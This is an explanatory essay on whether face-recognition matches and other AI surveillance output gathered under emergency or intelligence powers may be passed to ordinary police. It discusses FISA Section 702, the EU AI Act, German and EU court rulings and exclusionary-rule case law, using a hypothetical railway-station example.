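# Keeping AI surveillance output gathered under emergency powers out of ordinary policing

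## How emergency surveillance reaches ordinary police work

In most democracies, police need a reason to collect information about a person. This is usually a suspicion based on specific facts, and for more intrusive methods a judge must approve first. Governments also hold exceptional authorities, which are powers to collect information under looser conditions after an attack, against foreign spies, or when there is no time to find a judge.

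Information gathered under emergency powers often stays useful long after the emergency. Camera footage from the hunt for a bomber also shows pickpockets, and intercepted messages about a foreign government may mention tax fraud. Detectives would like to have both, and AI has made it more urgent to decide whether to let them, because software can turn a month of footage or a few million messages into a name and a place that any officer can act on.

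### Three kinds of exceptional authority

A declared emergency temporarily changes the rules for a whole country. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state depart from some of its obligations in war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, which allowed prefects, who represent the state locally, to order home searches without a judge's warrant. Defenders of the lower threshold argue that investigators do not know whom to suspect just after an attack, so requiring a suspect first would stop them from looking. They also point to the time limit, though the French emergency lasted almost two years.

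Standing national-security powers need no emergency declaration. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) dominates American debate about these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the ordinary part of the Act requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead reviewed one set of procedures submitted by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and its approval covered up to a year of collection aimed at foreigners abroad. The collection also included messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners.

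Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027 and that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the next Congress sits. According to the Congressional Research Service, two Senate committee chairs also wrote to the administration asking it to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

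In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained why intelligence services may collect data more freely than police. Intelligence services mainly inform policy-makers, and they may collect early and widely because they cannot go on to use force against anyone. Police can use force, so they need specific grounds, such as a suspected crime or a danger. The justification for broad collection fails once the results reach the police. The court therefore held that a state may not get round the stricter police rules by having an agency with looser rules collect the data and pass it on. It worried much less about data going from police to intelligence services, since that data has already met the stricter test.

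Urgent authorisations are part of ordinary law. They leave the legal test roughly unchanged but let officers act before a judge has applied it. For example, the U.S. Code regulates pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a phone contacts and who contacts it, but not what is said. In an emergency, officers may install one without a court order if grounds for an order already exist and the order follows within 48 hours. Emergencies include danger of death, but also "conspiratorial activities characteristic of organized crime", which some police units investigate routinely.

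Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, generally bans police from using live face recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions for aims such as preventing a terrorist attack. Even when an exception applies, police need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data along with all "results and outputs".

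That last phrase is unusual because it covers the software's output as well as the recordings. But *Recital 35*, the European Commission's accompanying explanation, exempts input that the police acquired lawfully under another law. After a refusal, police could therefore keep footage from a station's normal security cameras, though they would have to delete the matches. Deletion also does little about an officer who has already acted on a match and remembers the name.

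What counts as exceptional also depends on the country. A camera system that one country allows only for a terrorist threat or a similarly grave reason can be used against neighbourhood crime in another. British police already use live face recognition routinely. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and promises a specific law to replace the present patchwork of rules.

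### What the software produces

An AI output is anything a system derives from collected data. The main kinds are these:

- A match pairs a face, voice or number plate with an entry on a list. After riots in October 2026 the French justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that police would use face recognition to compare mugshots with images on social media, as The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026) reported.
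- A score puts a number on a person or event, such as an estimated risk of violence.
- A flag marks something for attention, for example an unattended bag or an odd series of payments.
- A link connects people, places or things. Many links together make a chart of who knows whom.
- A summary condenses messages, footage or files into a few paragraphs.
- A trained model keeps patterns from the data in a form that can outlast the data itself.

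Some of these outputs are new information that nobody had when the collection ended. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made this point about data-mining, the automated search of large stores of data for connections. Analysis in several steps can raise new suspicions about people and may lead to operations against them, which the court treated as a further intrusion on top of the original collection. The authorities had not yet used the power under review, so the court was concerned with what such analysis allows rather than with a record of abuse.

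An output also moves between agencies far more easily than the data behind it. A month of video from a large station takes up a lot of storage, and someone has to watch it, whereas "Probable match, platform 4, 18:10" fits in a text message. The message reads like a conclusion someone reached after investigating, but it means only that a similarity score passed a cut-off somebody chose. It can also leave out the camera, the watchlist, the error rate and the legal power that allowed the screening, so an officer who receives it may not know that any restriction applies.

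The AI Act forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of live biometric identification. This helps against the crudest misuse, but does little about an officer who starts with a match and then finds one more fact to support the decision.

### An invented case: the station cameras

In a hypothetical case, a bomb explodes in a city's main railway station. Under an emergency order, the security service connects the station's cameras to face-recognition software and checks everyone who passes against a watchlist of people it wants to find in connection with the attack. People pass the cameras 1,000,000 times a day, and the software produces one false match for every 10,000 passes. The service keeps the footage and the matches for 30 days.

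The false matches then come to:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 a day

100 × 30 = 3,000 in 30 days

Even an error rate of 0.01 per cent fills the system with innocent people. If one person who really is on the watchlist walks through each day and the software never misses, 100 of the 101 daily alerts are wrong. A commuter who passes twice a day, 60 times in the month, would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of at least one false match if the errors fell at random. They probably would not, because software that confuses someone's face with a face on the watchlist today is likely to do it again tomorrow. The month's 3,000 false matches would therefore fall on fewer people, some of them many times over. Real deployments are hard to compare with these figures. The Home Office's announcement about Croydon, for example, reports arrests but not the number of false matches.

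Within the 30 days, the stored footage shows a man at a small drug sale on the station concourse. He is on no watchlist and has no connection to the bombing. No ordinary power in this imaginary country would have let police screen a million passages a day to catch him.

Better software would help the people wrongly identified in the 3,000 false matches, whose complaint is about accuracy, but it would not resolve the man's complaint. The footage of him may be perfectly accurate. He objects that the state obtained it on terms it accepted only because of a bomb.

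### Five routes into policing

Information about the man can reach the drug squad in several ways, and a safeguard that blocks one may leave the others open.

The most visible route is evidence in court, where the prosecutor plays the footage, the defence sees it, and a judge can rule on it. Many legal systems have an exclusionary rule, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of a trial. The rule can extend to derivative evidence, which police find by following up other evidence, such as scales and cash found in the man's flat after the footage leads officers there. American lawyers call such items "fruit of the poisonous tree" when the first step was unlawful. The defence would struggle to meet that condition in the station case, because the cameras ran under a valid emergency order. Unless the law treats reusing the footage as a breach in its own right, the rule may not exclude anything.

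The footage may also never appear in court. Someone in the security service might call the drug squad and suggest watching a certain man at a certain time. This tip is a lead, which points investigators to a person or place without becoming evidence itself. Officers stop the man, find drugs, and write up a case that begins with the stop. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, an investigation of American criminal cases, describes a similar possibility in which police use flawed face recognition on security video to identify a suspect in a shop robbery. They do not want to reveal the software, so they send an informant to talk to the suspect and present that conversation as the start of the inquiry. Building a second trail of evidence to hide the first is called parallel construction. A judge who does not know about the software cannot ask whether it works or whether its use was legal.

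A detective can also upload a photograph of the man and search the footage already on the server. This collects nothing new, so it needs no new authorisation unless the law treats the search itself as an intrusion. Americans have argued about this under Section 702, where a US-person query searches stored messages using a term linked to an American or a US resident, such as an email address. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute placed special limits on queries by the FBI because it is also a law-enforcement agency. One bill now before Congress would go further by requiring a warrant for searches on Americans. Ron Wyden, the senator who has pressed longest for such reforms, told Sledge in November 2026 that real change had never felt so close.

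When data is transferred in bulk, the agency that collected it no longer chooses the targets. The security service might give the city police a copy of the whole month of footage, or only the file of matches, including false ones. A shared database has much the same effect. Germany's counter-terrorism database, which police and intelligence services use jointly, began mostly as an index. An officer could see that another agency held information on a person but had to request it, except in urgent cases, when the officer could open the fuller entries directly. From 2015, an amendment let the agencies mine the combined data for connections. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the part that allowed this for prosecuting terrorist offences, because the legislature had not set a high enough threshold of suspicion.

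The slowest route is through parliament, which can make the exceptional power or tool permanent, or keep extending it. A French law for the 2024 Paris Olympics authorised a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses camera images automatically. The law covered a special event, not a declared emergency, but the pattern is the same. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, reviewed the trial and found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. This finding could have ended the trial, but it became an argument for extending it. Molac and Huwart (2025), in *Amendement N° CL22*, tried to delete a renewal to the end of 2027, arguing that it would make mass surveillance ordinary after a very mixed evaluation and might lead to face recognition. Their amendment failed. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower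 house, proposed an end date of 31 December 2030. If the imaginary parliament did the same with the station cameras, the drug squad would no longer need the other routes.

### Two common limits and four positions

Most laws on surveillance data rely on two kinds of limit, purpose limitation and minimisation. Purpose limitation requires an agency holding data for one stated purpose to have a fresh justification before using it for another. Minimisation restricts how long an agency may keep personal data it picks up incidentally, who may see it, and who else may receive it. At the station, a ban on using the footage for anything except the bombing would be purpose limitation, and a rule requiring deletion after 30 days would be minimisation. A country can have one without the other, and the deletion rule alone would not protect the man if the detective searched the footage on day 20.

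People who want to keep such material out of routine policing disagree about where to stop it. Some would exclude the evidence in court, so that police gain nothing at trial from footage they should not have used. Others would bar the transfer itself, unless the police could lawfully have collected the same information for the drug case. A third group would let the agencies share, arguing that ignoring evidence of crime also harms people, and would rely on search rules, logs, audits and outside supervisors to catch abuse. A fourth group distrusts rules that a frightened government can rewrite. They want engineers to build the station system so that it deletes every face that matches nothing on the watchlist and leaves no footage for the detective to search.

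## The case for excluding the evidence in court

Detectives want the station footage because it could help convict someone. If no judge will let a jury see it, they have much less reason to ask the security service for a copy. Supporters like exclusion because it works through the officers' own incentives and does not depend on someone guarding the server or detecting the phone call between agencies.

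The U.S. Supreme Court's *Elkins et al. v. United States* (1960) contains one of the fullest statements of the argument. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, described the exclusionary rule as "calculated to prevent, not to repair". Excluding the evidence gives officers less to gain from another unlawful search, though it does not undo the one already carried out.

The obvious objection to excluding evidence is that guilty people go free. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in 1926 that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered." John Henry Wigmore, a scholar of evidence law, imagined a judge releasing both Titus, who ran an illegal lottery, and Flavius, who violated the constitution to catch him. The judge says this will teach people like Flavius to behave.

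Stewart answered with a point from an earlier dissent by Justice Robert Jackson. Many unlawful searches of innocent people turn up nothing and lead to no arrest, so no court ever hears about them. Judges can protect those people only indirectly, by refusing evidence against guilty people who do reach court. Mass surveillance strengthens Jackson's point, because the man selling drugs may be the only person the station cameras record who ever gets to complain to a judge. Supporters of exclusion add that he would also have gone free if the police had followed the rules, since they would not have had the footage.

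Stewart admitted that no statistics showed fewer unlawful searches in states with the exclusionary rule, and he doubted that anyone could collect conclusive ones. He relied instead on experience. Federal courts had excluded evidence for almost half a century without making the FBI ineffective, and 26 of the 50 states by then excluded at least some unlawfully seized evidence. California's supreme court had adopted the rule in 1955 because, in its view, other remedies had "completely failed" to make police obey the constitution. Less than two years later, the state's attorney general called the effects excellent. This experience shows that police can work under the rule, but it doesn't establish that the rule changes what they do.

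*Elkins* also argues that a court takes part in the illegality when it convicts someone on unlawfully seized evidence. Stewart quoted an earlier ruling that such courts become "accomplices in willful disobedience of law". This argument does not depend on deterrence, so a judge who accepts it would exclude the evidence even if no officer ever learned of the decision.

Exclusion also provides a remedy for the person whose rights the police violated. Suing an officer is slow and uncertain, and money does little for someone in prison. The Supreme Court once relied on this idea, but in *United States v. Calandra* (1974) it described the rule mainly as a deterrent and said it was not a personal right of the defendant. That choice has had large consequences, because a court that considers only deterrence can drop the rule wherever it expects little deterrence.

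### How the American rule grew

The federal rule dates from *Weeks v. United States* (1914), in which the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not use evidence that federal officers had seized unconstitutionally. Weeks's conviction for sending lottery tickets through the post relied on evidence from a warrantless search, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site. The Court reasoned that if such evidence were allowed, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches would be "of no value" to people in his position.

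Federal officers soon tried to get around this. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), they had unlawfully taken a company's papers, and a judge ordered them to return the papers. They kept photographs and copies, which prosecutors used to identify the originals they wanted to subpoena. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled that the government could not use knowledge gained by its own wrong, whatever form that knowledge took. On this reasoning, a face match or a summary should be no more admissible than the footage or messages behind it if the original collection was unlawful.

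*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) involved a longer chain of evidence. Narcotics agents in San Francisco broke into James Wah Toy's laundry and arrested him without good grounds. Toy told them about a man named Johnny Yee, who handed over heroin and named Toy and Wong Sun. The Court excluded Toy's statement and the heroin from the case against Toy because the agents had exploited the unlawful arrest to get both. It allowed Wong Sun's confession, although his arrest was also unlawful, because he had gone home and voluntarily returned several days later to talk.

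The heroin could also be used as evidence against Wong Sun, because taking it from Yee had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy. Defendants who want evidence excluded generally have to show a violation of their own rights. This requirement seriously limits exclusion in bulk data cases, where an unlawful search of one person's messages may produce the evidence against someone else.

### When another agency did the searching

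After *Weeks*, federal prosecutors could still use evidence that state or local police had seized unlawfully and handed over, because the Court then read the Fourth Amendment as binding only the federal government. Lawyers called this the "silver platter" doctrine. Judges excluded the evidence if a federal agent had joined the search or if state officers had acted solely on the federal government's behalf, but they spent decades trying to work out how much federal involvement was too much, and the results were inconsistent.

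*Elkins* shows how convenient the arrangement could be. Police in Oregon searched a home for obscene films, found none, and took what looked like wiretapping equipment and recordings. Two state courts held the search unlawful. Federal officers then used a federal warrant to take the items from the bank deposit box where state officials had stored them, and federal prosecutors brought their own case. The trial judge let the prosecutors use the items because no federal agent had known about the search until "they read about it in the newspaper".

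The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Elkins*. In 1949 it had recognised that the federal Constitution also forbids unreasonable searches by state officers, which removed the original reason for treating state and federal searches differently. Stewart thought the distinction made no sense to the victim, whose rights suffered equally either way. The doctrine also gave federal officers a reason to stay out of joint investigations and quietly encourage state colleagues to break the rules. Federal judges then had to apply the federal standard to state searches, whatever a state court had decided. A year later, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, the Court required state courts to exclude evidence from unconstitutional searches too.

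Supporters of exclusion think the same temptation exists between intelligence services and police. A detective who is not allowed to screen a station has reason to hope that the security service will. But *Elkins* applies only partly, because the Oregon officers in that case had broken the law and the security service at the station has not.

### Four ways to keep the evidence

Even after an unlawful search, the prosecution has several ways to save its case.

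The police may use evidence that they also obtained from a lawful source independent of the violation. Holmes had allowed for this in *Silverthorne*, and *Murray v. United States* (1988) extended it. Federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning the entry, and returned to seize the bales. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence could be admitted if the second search was "wholly independent" of the first. It was not independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the judge what they saw and this had affected the decision to issue it. The Court sent the case back for findings on the agents' motives.

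*"Fruit of the Poisonous Tree" Doctrine*, a treatise chapter, quotes the usual justification for this independent-source rule: exclusion should leave police "in the same, not a worse position". A law-journal note, *Fourth Amendment-An Acceptable Erosion of the Exclusionary Rule* (1988), described *Murray* as a substantial expansion of the rule. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, warning that officers would search first and get a warrant only if they found something. His worry applies more strongly to a database, because a secret search leaves no physical trace. A detective who has already seen the drug sale on film can use parallel construction to make a later warrant look independent.

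Inevitable discovery covers evidence that police obtained unlawfully but would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by getting him to lead officers to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area. The Court admitted the evidence, holding that prosecutors need only show that lawful methods would more likely than not have turned it up. In the station case, a prosecutor might argue that the ordinary security cameras had recorded the same sale. The defence would question whether anyone would have watched those two minutes of film, since a recording that nobody would have watched does not make discovery inevitable.

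Attenuation applies when the link between the violation and the evidence has become too weak to matter, as with Wong Sun's return several days later. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court told judges to consider how much time had passed, what had happened in between, and how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man without sufficient grounds, checked his name, and found an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic matter. The officer arrested and searched him and found methamphetamine. The Court held that the warrant broke the link between the illegal stop and the drugs, although only minutes had passed. This exception is generous to police with access to large databases, because a check on almost any group of people will find a few with old warrants.

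The good-faith exception matters most for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) states that it applies when officers "act with an objectively reasonable good-faith belief that their conduct is lawful". It first covered officers who relied on a judge's faulty warrant. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Court extended it to officers who reasonably relied on a statute that judges later struck down. An officer following an emergency law will usually fit that description. In *Hasbajrami*, a judge found warrantless searches of Section 702 data unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the exception.

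The reasoning is consistent if the only aim is to deter police misconduct, because an officer who obeyed the law as it stood did nothing that needs deterring. It is much less satisfying to someone who thinks courts should not use unlawfully obtained evidence. It also means that the first people caught under an emergency law are the least likely to benefit if a court later strikes it down.

### The rule Congress wrote for intelligence data

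The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has its own exclusion rule, which in some ways reaches further than the constitutional one. It applies from the moment the information is shared. Under the U.S. Code's *Use of information*, anyone who discloses the results of electronic surveillance to law enforcement must attach a statement about their use in criminal proceedings. Using the results, or anything derived from them, in those proceedings requires "the advance authorization of the Attorney General".

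The government must also notify the person affected before it uses the material against them. The duty applies whenever officials intend to "enter into evidence or otherwise use or disclose" information "obtained or derived from" the surveillance. It covers "any trial, hearing, or other proceeding" before a court, agency or other authority. State prosecutors have the same duty and must also tell the Attorney General. On its face, "derived" covers items such as the scales and cash that police find after following up an intercepted call, though prosecutors may not read it that way.

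Someone who receives a notice can ask a judge to suppress the evidence on either of two grounds:

- "the information was unlawfully acquired"
- the surveillance "was not made in conformity with an order of authorization or approval"

If the Attorney General swears that an open hearing would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance order and related papers in private, without the defence. The judge may show the defendant parts of them only where this is "necessary to make an accurate determination of the legality of the surveillance", so the defence may have to argue its motion without seeing them. The judge must suppress the evidence if the surveillance was unlawful and otherwise deny the motion, though due process may still require some disclosure. Neither ground for suppression helps a defendant whose main complaint is that the authorities lawfully collected the evidence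 for one purpose and then used it in a prosecution for another.

A separate provision does address that complaint for Section 702. The U.S. Code's *Use of information acquired under this subchapter* brings Section 702 material under the notice and suppression rules above and adds a limit for US persons, who include permanent residents as well as citizens. Information about such a person "shall not be used in evidence against that United States person" in a criminal proceeding unless an exception applies. The U.S. Code lets prosecutors use it if the FBI first obtained an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to see it. They may also use it if the Attorney General determines that the case relates to national security or involves one of the following:

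- death, kidnapping or serious bodily injury
- certain offences against children
- destruction of critical infrastructure
- cybersecurity
- transnational crime, including drug trafficking and organised crime
- human trafficking

The Attorney General's determination "is not subject to judicial review", and some of the categories are broad. A local drug dealer is probably outside them, but a prosecutor could try to include him by tracing his supply across a border. The text also restricts only use "in evidence", so it does not stop an agent from reading a message and using it to decide whom to follow.

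This provision lapsed along with Section 702, but the Congressional Research Service says the repealed rules still apply to orders already in effect, so the limit remains in force for now. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, negotiators had not agreed on whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

### Uses that never reach a criminal trial

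Most police work happens before a trial or without one. In *Calandra*, federal agents searching a business for gambling records found papers that suggested loan-sharking. A judge held the search unlawful, but the Supreme Court still let a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious federal charges, question the owner about the papers. The Court thought excluding such evidence at trial would deter police enough, and that arguments about searches would slow grand juries.

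In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Court similarly held that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings because they are civil proceedings, although a plurality left open a possible exception for egregious violations. The surveillance statute goes further, since its notice and suppression rules cover agency hearings, but its list of crimes for which Section 702 material may be used restricts only criminal proceedings. A permanent resident could therefore keep a message out of a criminal trial but still have it used against them in a deportation hearing.

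The exclusion rule is even harder to rely on when police use the output only as a lead. If they follow up a match and find nothing, there is no trial and nothing to exclude, so the rule doesn't help the commuter whom the station software repeatedly mistakes for a suspect. It also does little for many guilty defendants, since most American convictions come from guilty pleas, often before any judge has looked at how the investigation began. Supporters can fairly reply that a prosecutor with weaker evidence has to offer a better deal. But that helps only if the defence knows enough to threaten a challenge, and it may not if it wasn't given notice.

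### European courts and the fairness of the trial

The European Court of Human Rights has no general exclusionary rule. It leaves the admission of evidence to national courts and considers whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. It looks at how the authorities obtained the evidence, whether the evidence was reliable, whether the defence could challenge its authenticity and oppose its use, and what else supported the conviction. However, using statements obtained by torture automatically makes a trial unfair.

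Using evidence obtained in breach of privacy usually does not make a trial unfair. In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), police bugged a house when no statute regulated such devices, and the recording was practically the whole case against a man accused of importing heroin. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life but still held that the trial was fair. He had been able to contest the recording at every stage, and nobody doubted that it was genuine.

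This approach protects defendants better against unreliable evidence than against officials who overreach. A clear film of a drug sale would probably be admitted, but a face match might be excluded if the police refused to reveal the cut-off score, the image quality or the software's error rate, because the defence could not then test it. Turkish courts treated use of the ByLock messaging app as proof of terrorist membership, and the resulting litigation was decided partly on defendants' inability to challenge the data.

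*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020) concerned laws that made phone and internet companies keep data on all their customers. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts normally decide whether unlawfully retained data is admissible, but must disregard it if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it belongs to a technical field that judges do not know, and it is likely to have a dominant influence on the findings of fact. The test, which comes from a 2003 case about food samples, suits AI outputs rather well. Few judges can examine a face-recognition system, and a match score can easily determine the outcome of a case. But the test excludes only data that the defence cannot contest, so a prosecutor who discloses enough about the software may avoid exclusion.

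Irish law is closer to the American approach. For 25 years, Irish courts excluded almost any evidence that police had obtained through a deliberate act that breached constitutional rights, even if the officer did not know the act was unlawful. In *DPP v JC* (2015), a narrow majority of the Supreme Court relaxed this rule. The prosecution must now justify admitting evidence obtained unconstitutionally. If officers knew that they were violating someone's rights, the court excludes the evidence in all but exceptional circumstances. If they did not know, the prosecution can still use the evidence by showing that the breach was inadvertent or arose from later legal developments. Even then, courts exclude evidence that nobody could have obtained constitutionally.

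The Irish Supreme Court has read that backstop more narrowly than it sounds, though it seems to cover the man at the station, since no ordinary power would have let police collect the footage of him. *Supreme Court*, in Irish Legal News, reports that in 2024 the court heard an appeal from Caolan Smyth, who had been convicted of attempted murder partly on phone location data. Companies had kept the data under a 2011 law that covered all their customers, and the EU court's later ruling in the Dwyer case made clear that such blanket retention was unlawful for fighting crime.

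The Irish judges upheld the conviction. Police had relied on a law that was in force, the crime was serious, their access had been limited and targeted, and nobody had disputed the data's reliability. Mr Justice Maurice Collins also declined to require prosecutors to identify a hypothetical law under which the data could have been lawful. He understood the backstop as covering things like torture or breaches of lawyer-client confidentiality. So a method can be too broad for the police to use lawfully and still produce admissible evidence.

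### The man on the concourse

Unless a law restricts reuse of the footage, the man has a weak case in an American court. Even without the valid emergency order, a judge might not consider the filming a search under the Fourth Amendment, since anyone on the concourse could have watched the sale. His case would be little stronger at the European Court of Human Rights if the footage is clear and his lawyer can examine it.

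His position changes if the emergency law allows the footage to be used only in the bombing inquiry, because giving it to the drug squad is then itself unlawful. An Irish court could exclude the footage if it also found a breach of his constitutional rights and the officers knew what they were doing. American courts rarely exclude evidence just because officers broke a statute, unless the statute requires it. The emergency law would therefore have to make the footage inadmissible in any other case, along with the drugs, scales and cash that police found by following it up.

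A parliament could fairly easily write an exclusion clause for footage of a small drug sale, but the drafting would be harder if the same camera had filmed a murder. Few legislators would want to keep that footage from a jury, and once they make an exception for murder, they have to decide whether it also covers rape, armed robbery or possession of a large amount of cocaine.

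## The case for barring the transfer unless police could have collected the data themselves

Even a well-drafted clause excluding evidence has no effect until someone stands trial. By then the security service may have phoned the drug squad, and officers may have followed a suspect for a week and searched his flat. Supporters of a bar on transfer want the law to apply earlier, by letting the service share information only if the police could lawfully have collected it themselves for the same inquiry.

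The bar would cover leads as well as evidence, because supporters regard the transfer itself as an intrusion. A security service that notices a drug sale can write a report about it, but in Germany, at least, it has traditionally had no power to arrest anyone, so the seller is much worse off once the drug squad knows. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been developing a similar rule since 1999.

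### Five German judgments

In 1994 the German parliament widened the powers of the Federal Intelligence Service, its foreign intelligence agency. The service had previously scanned international communications only for signs of an armed attack on Germany. It could now also look for terrorism, arms trading, drug imports, counterfeiting and money laundering, without suspecting anyone in particular, and it had to share what it found with other authorities.

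The Federal Constitutional Court (1999) accepted most of the surveillance but objected to the rules for sharing the results. It held that the constitution's protection of private communications still applies after an agency has listened to them, and covers each later use of the data. Parliament could not have allowed scanning without suspicion to fight crime, so it could not let the authorities avoid that limit by reusing intelligence data. The service could still pass on individual findings after examining them carefully, but it could not give the police access to all its data.

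The judges required a transfer for prosecution to have as firm a factual basis as an ordinary wiretap. They would accept weaker indications for a transfer that might prevent a very grave crime, because the harm could still be averted. They also told parliament to require labels on the data, since an officer who finds an unlabeled intercept among other files cannot know that any limit applies to it. The law did not require anyone to record transfers either, so supervisors and courts could not check them properly.

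Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2013) reviewed the joint counter-terrorism database and stated that police and intelligence services may not, as a rule, exchange personal data. The judges thought the constitution intended such barriers between agencies, which ministers often describe as a defect. The court reasoned that German law "does not allow for a secret police", a phrase that in Germany recalls the Gestapo, which both spied on people and arrested them. An exception that could lead to police action needs "an exceptionally significant public interest".

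In the same judgment, the court said that the constitution requires the state to treat terrorist attacks as crimes, not as acts of war or as a state of emergency that suspends the usual legal guarantees. On this view, a station bombing gives the authorities a very good reason to investigate that attack but does not loosen the rules for everything else.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) then set out the test of hypothetical re-collection in full. The case concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office, which had powers to bug homes and search computers remotely to prevent terrorism. Under the test, the office may share the results for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow the authorities to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Because the test applies whether the recipient wants evidence or only a starting point for an investigation, it closes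 a gap in the exclusionary rule, at least on paper.

In its 2020 ruling on data-mining in the joint database, the Federal Constitutional Court applied the test to connections that software finds in stored data. The power to data-mine for prosecutions lacked a required threshold of suspicion based on specific facts, which is firmer than the initial suspicion with which German prosecutors normally open a case. Parliament had restricted the searches to defined projects and provided for outside supervision, but the court said that supervision could not replace a missing legal threshold. A 2023 ruling dealt with police analysis software.

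The strictest version of this rule is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022), which dealt with a domestic intelligence service. Bavaria's government argued that such services increasingly collect information for others to use. The court replied that a transfer to another authority is always a new purpose. It also refused to relax the requirements for transferring data that the service had obtained by fairly mild methods. An intelligence service combines many small pieces of information, often about people who have done nothing to attract attention, so judging each piece separately would understate the intrusion.

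### The test as a series of questions

For a transfer inside Germany, the questions are roughly these:

1. **Is this a new purpose?** An authority may generally reuse its own data for the same task and to protect the same interests, even as a mere lead. Giving the data to another authority is always a new purpose.
2. **Does the law allow both halves of the transfer?** The sender needs legal authority to disclose the data, and the recipient needs authority to receive and use it. The court compares this to a double door.
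3. **Is the new purpose serious enough?** It must be able to justify collecting the data again by comparably intrusive means. For intelligence data, that means protecting something like life, liberty, the security of the state or vital infrastructure, or prosecuting a particularly serious crime.
4. **Are there enough facts in this case?** For most police data, it is enough that the information gives a specific basis for further investigation. For intelligence data, police need at least an identifiable danger, and prosecutors need a suspicion based on specific facts.
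5. **Does the data come from a bugged home or a remote computer search?** If so, the conditions for the original surveillance apply all over again.

The fourth question is easier to answer for police data because the police already had to meet a strict threshold to collect it. Intelligence services did not have to meet that threshold, so it has to be applied when they transfer data to the police.

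The test is less strict than the word "hypothetical" suggests. German police could never have the broad powers of an intelligence service, so a literal reading would block the transfer of nearly everything the service knows. The court avoids this by saying it does not apply the test rigidly. A recipient without the sender's powers can still receive the data if it has a purpose that would justify its own intrusive surveillance, and facts to support that purpose. This makes the rule workable, but it also means police can sometimes receive data from a kind of mass collection that no legislature could have let them carry out.

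The limits are much stricter for data from bugged homes and remote computer searches. Suppose the Federal Criminal Police Office bugs a flat because it fears a bombing and hears the tenant talk vaguely about robbing a jeweller one day. Its officers may not use the remark even as a lead unless there is an acute danger. They may use data from a remote computer search only if there is an impending danger in the individual case. The court reasoned that these methods intrude so deeply on private life that each further use needs the same justification as the original surveillance.

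### The EU court's ranking of purposes

*GD v Commissioner of the Garda Siochana and Others*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2022, arose from Graham Dwyer's conviction for a 2012 murder. Police had used phone records kept under the same 2011 law as those in Caolan Smyth's case. EU law allows such blanket retention of traffic and location data only when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

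Denmark's government asked why police shouldn't use records to solve a serious crime if companies already hold them lawfully because of a security threat. The Court of Justice answered that access would then depend on whether the country happened to face such a threat. Police in a country under threat could look up a murder suspect's movements, while police investigating an identical murder in a neighbouring country without such a threat could not.

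The Court also ranks purposes, placing national security above serious crime and serious crime above ordinary crime. Authorities may normally open retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping it, or for a more important one. Police investigating a murder therefore cannot use records kept for national security. If they could, the Court added, the ban on keeping everyone's data to fight crime would have no effect. The judges said that even the duty to protect people from crime, which governments had cited, could not justify blanket retention.

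The Court did leave police other options. A state may require companies to keep data for a limited time on particular suspects or from particular places, such as stations. Police can also have companies preserve existing records soon after a crime. A court or independent body must normally approve access to any of this data beforehand, and an Irish chief superintendent did not count as independent. The Court again left admissibility to national law, and Dwyer's criminal appeal later failed.

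In 2023, the Court of Justice applied this ranking of aims to a misconduct inquiry in a Lithuanian case, C-162/22. The authorities had dismissed a prosecutor for giving a suspect and the suspect's lawyer information about an investigation, relying partly on phone records originally gathered to fight serious crime. The Court held that they could not reuse such records to investigate corruption-related misconduct in office, because that aim was less important than fighting serious crime. This applied even if the misconduct was grave and the records were entirely accurate.

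### A drug sale and a planned murder

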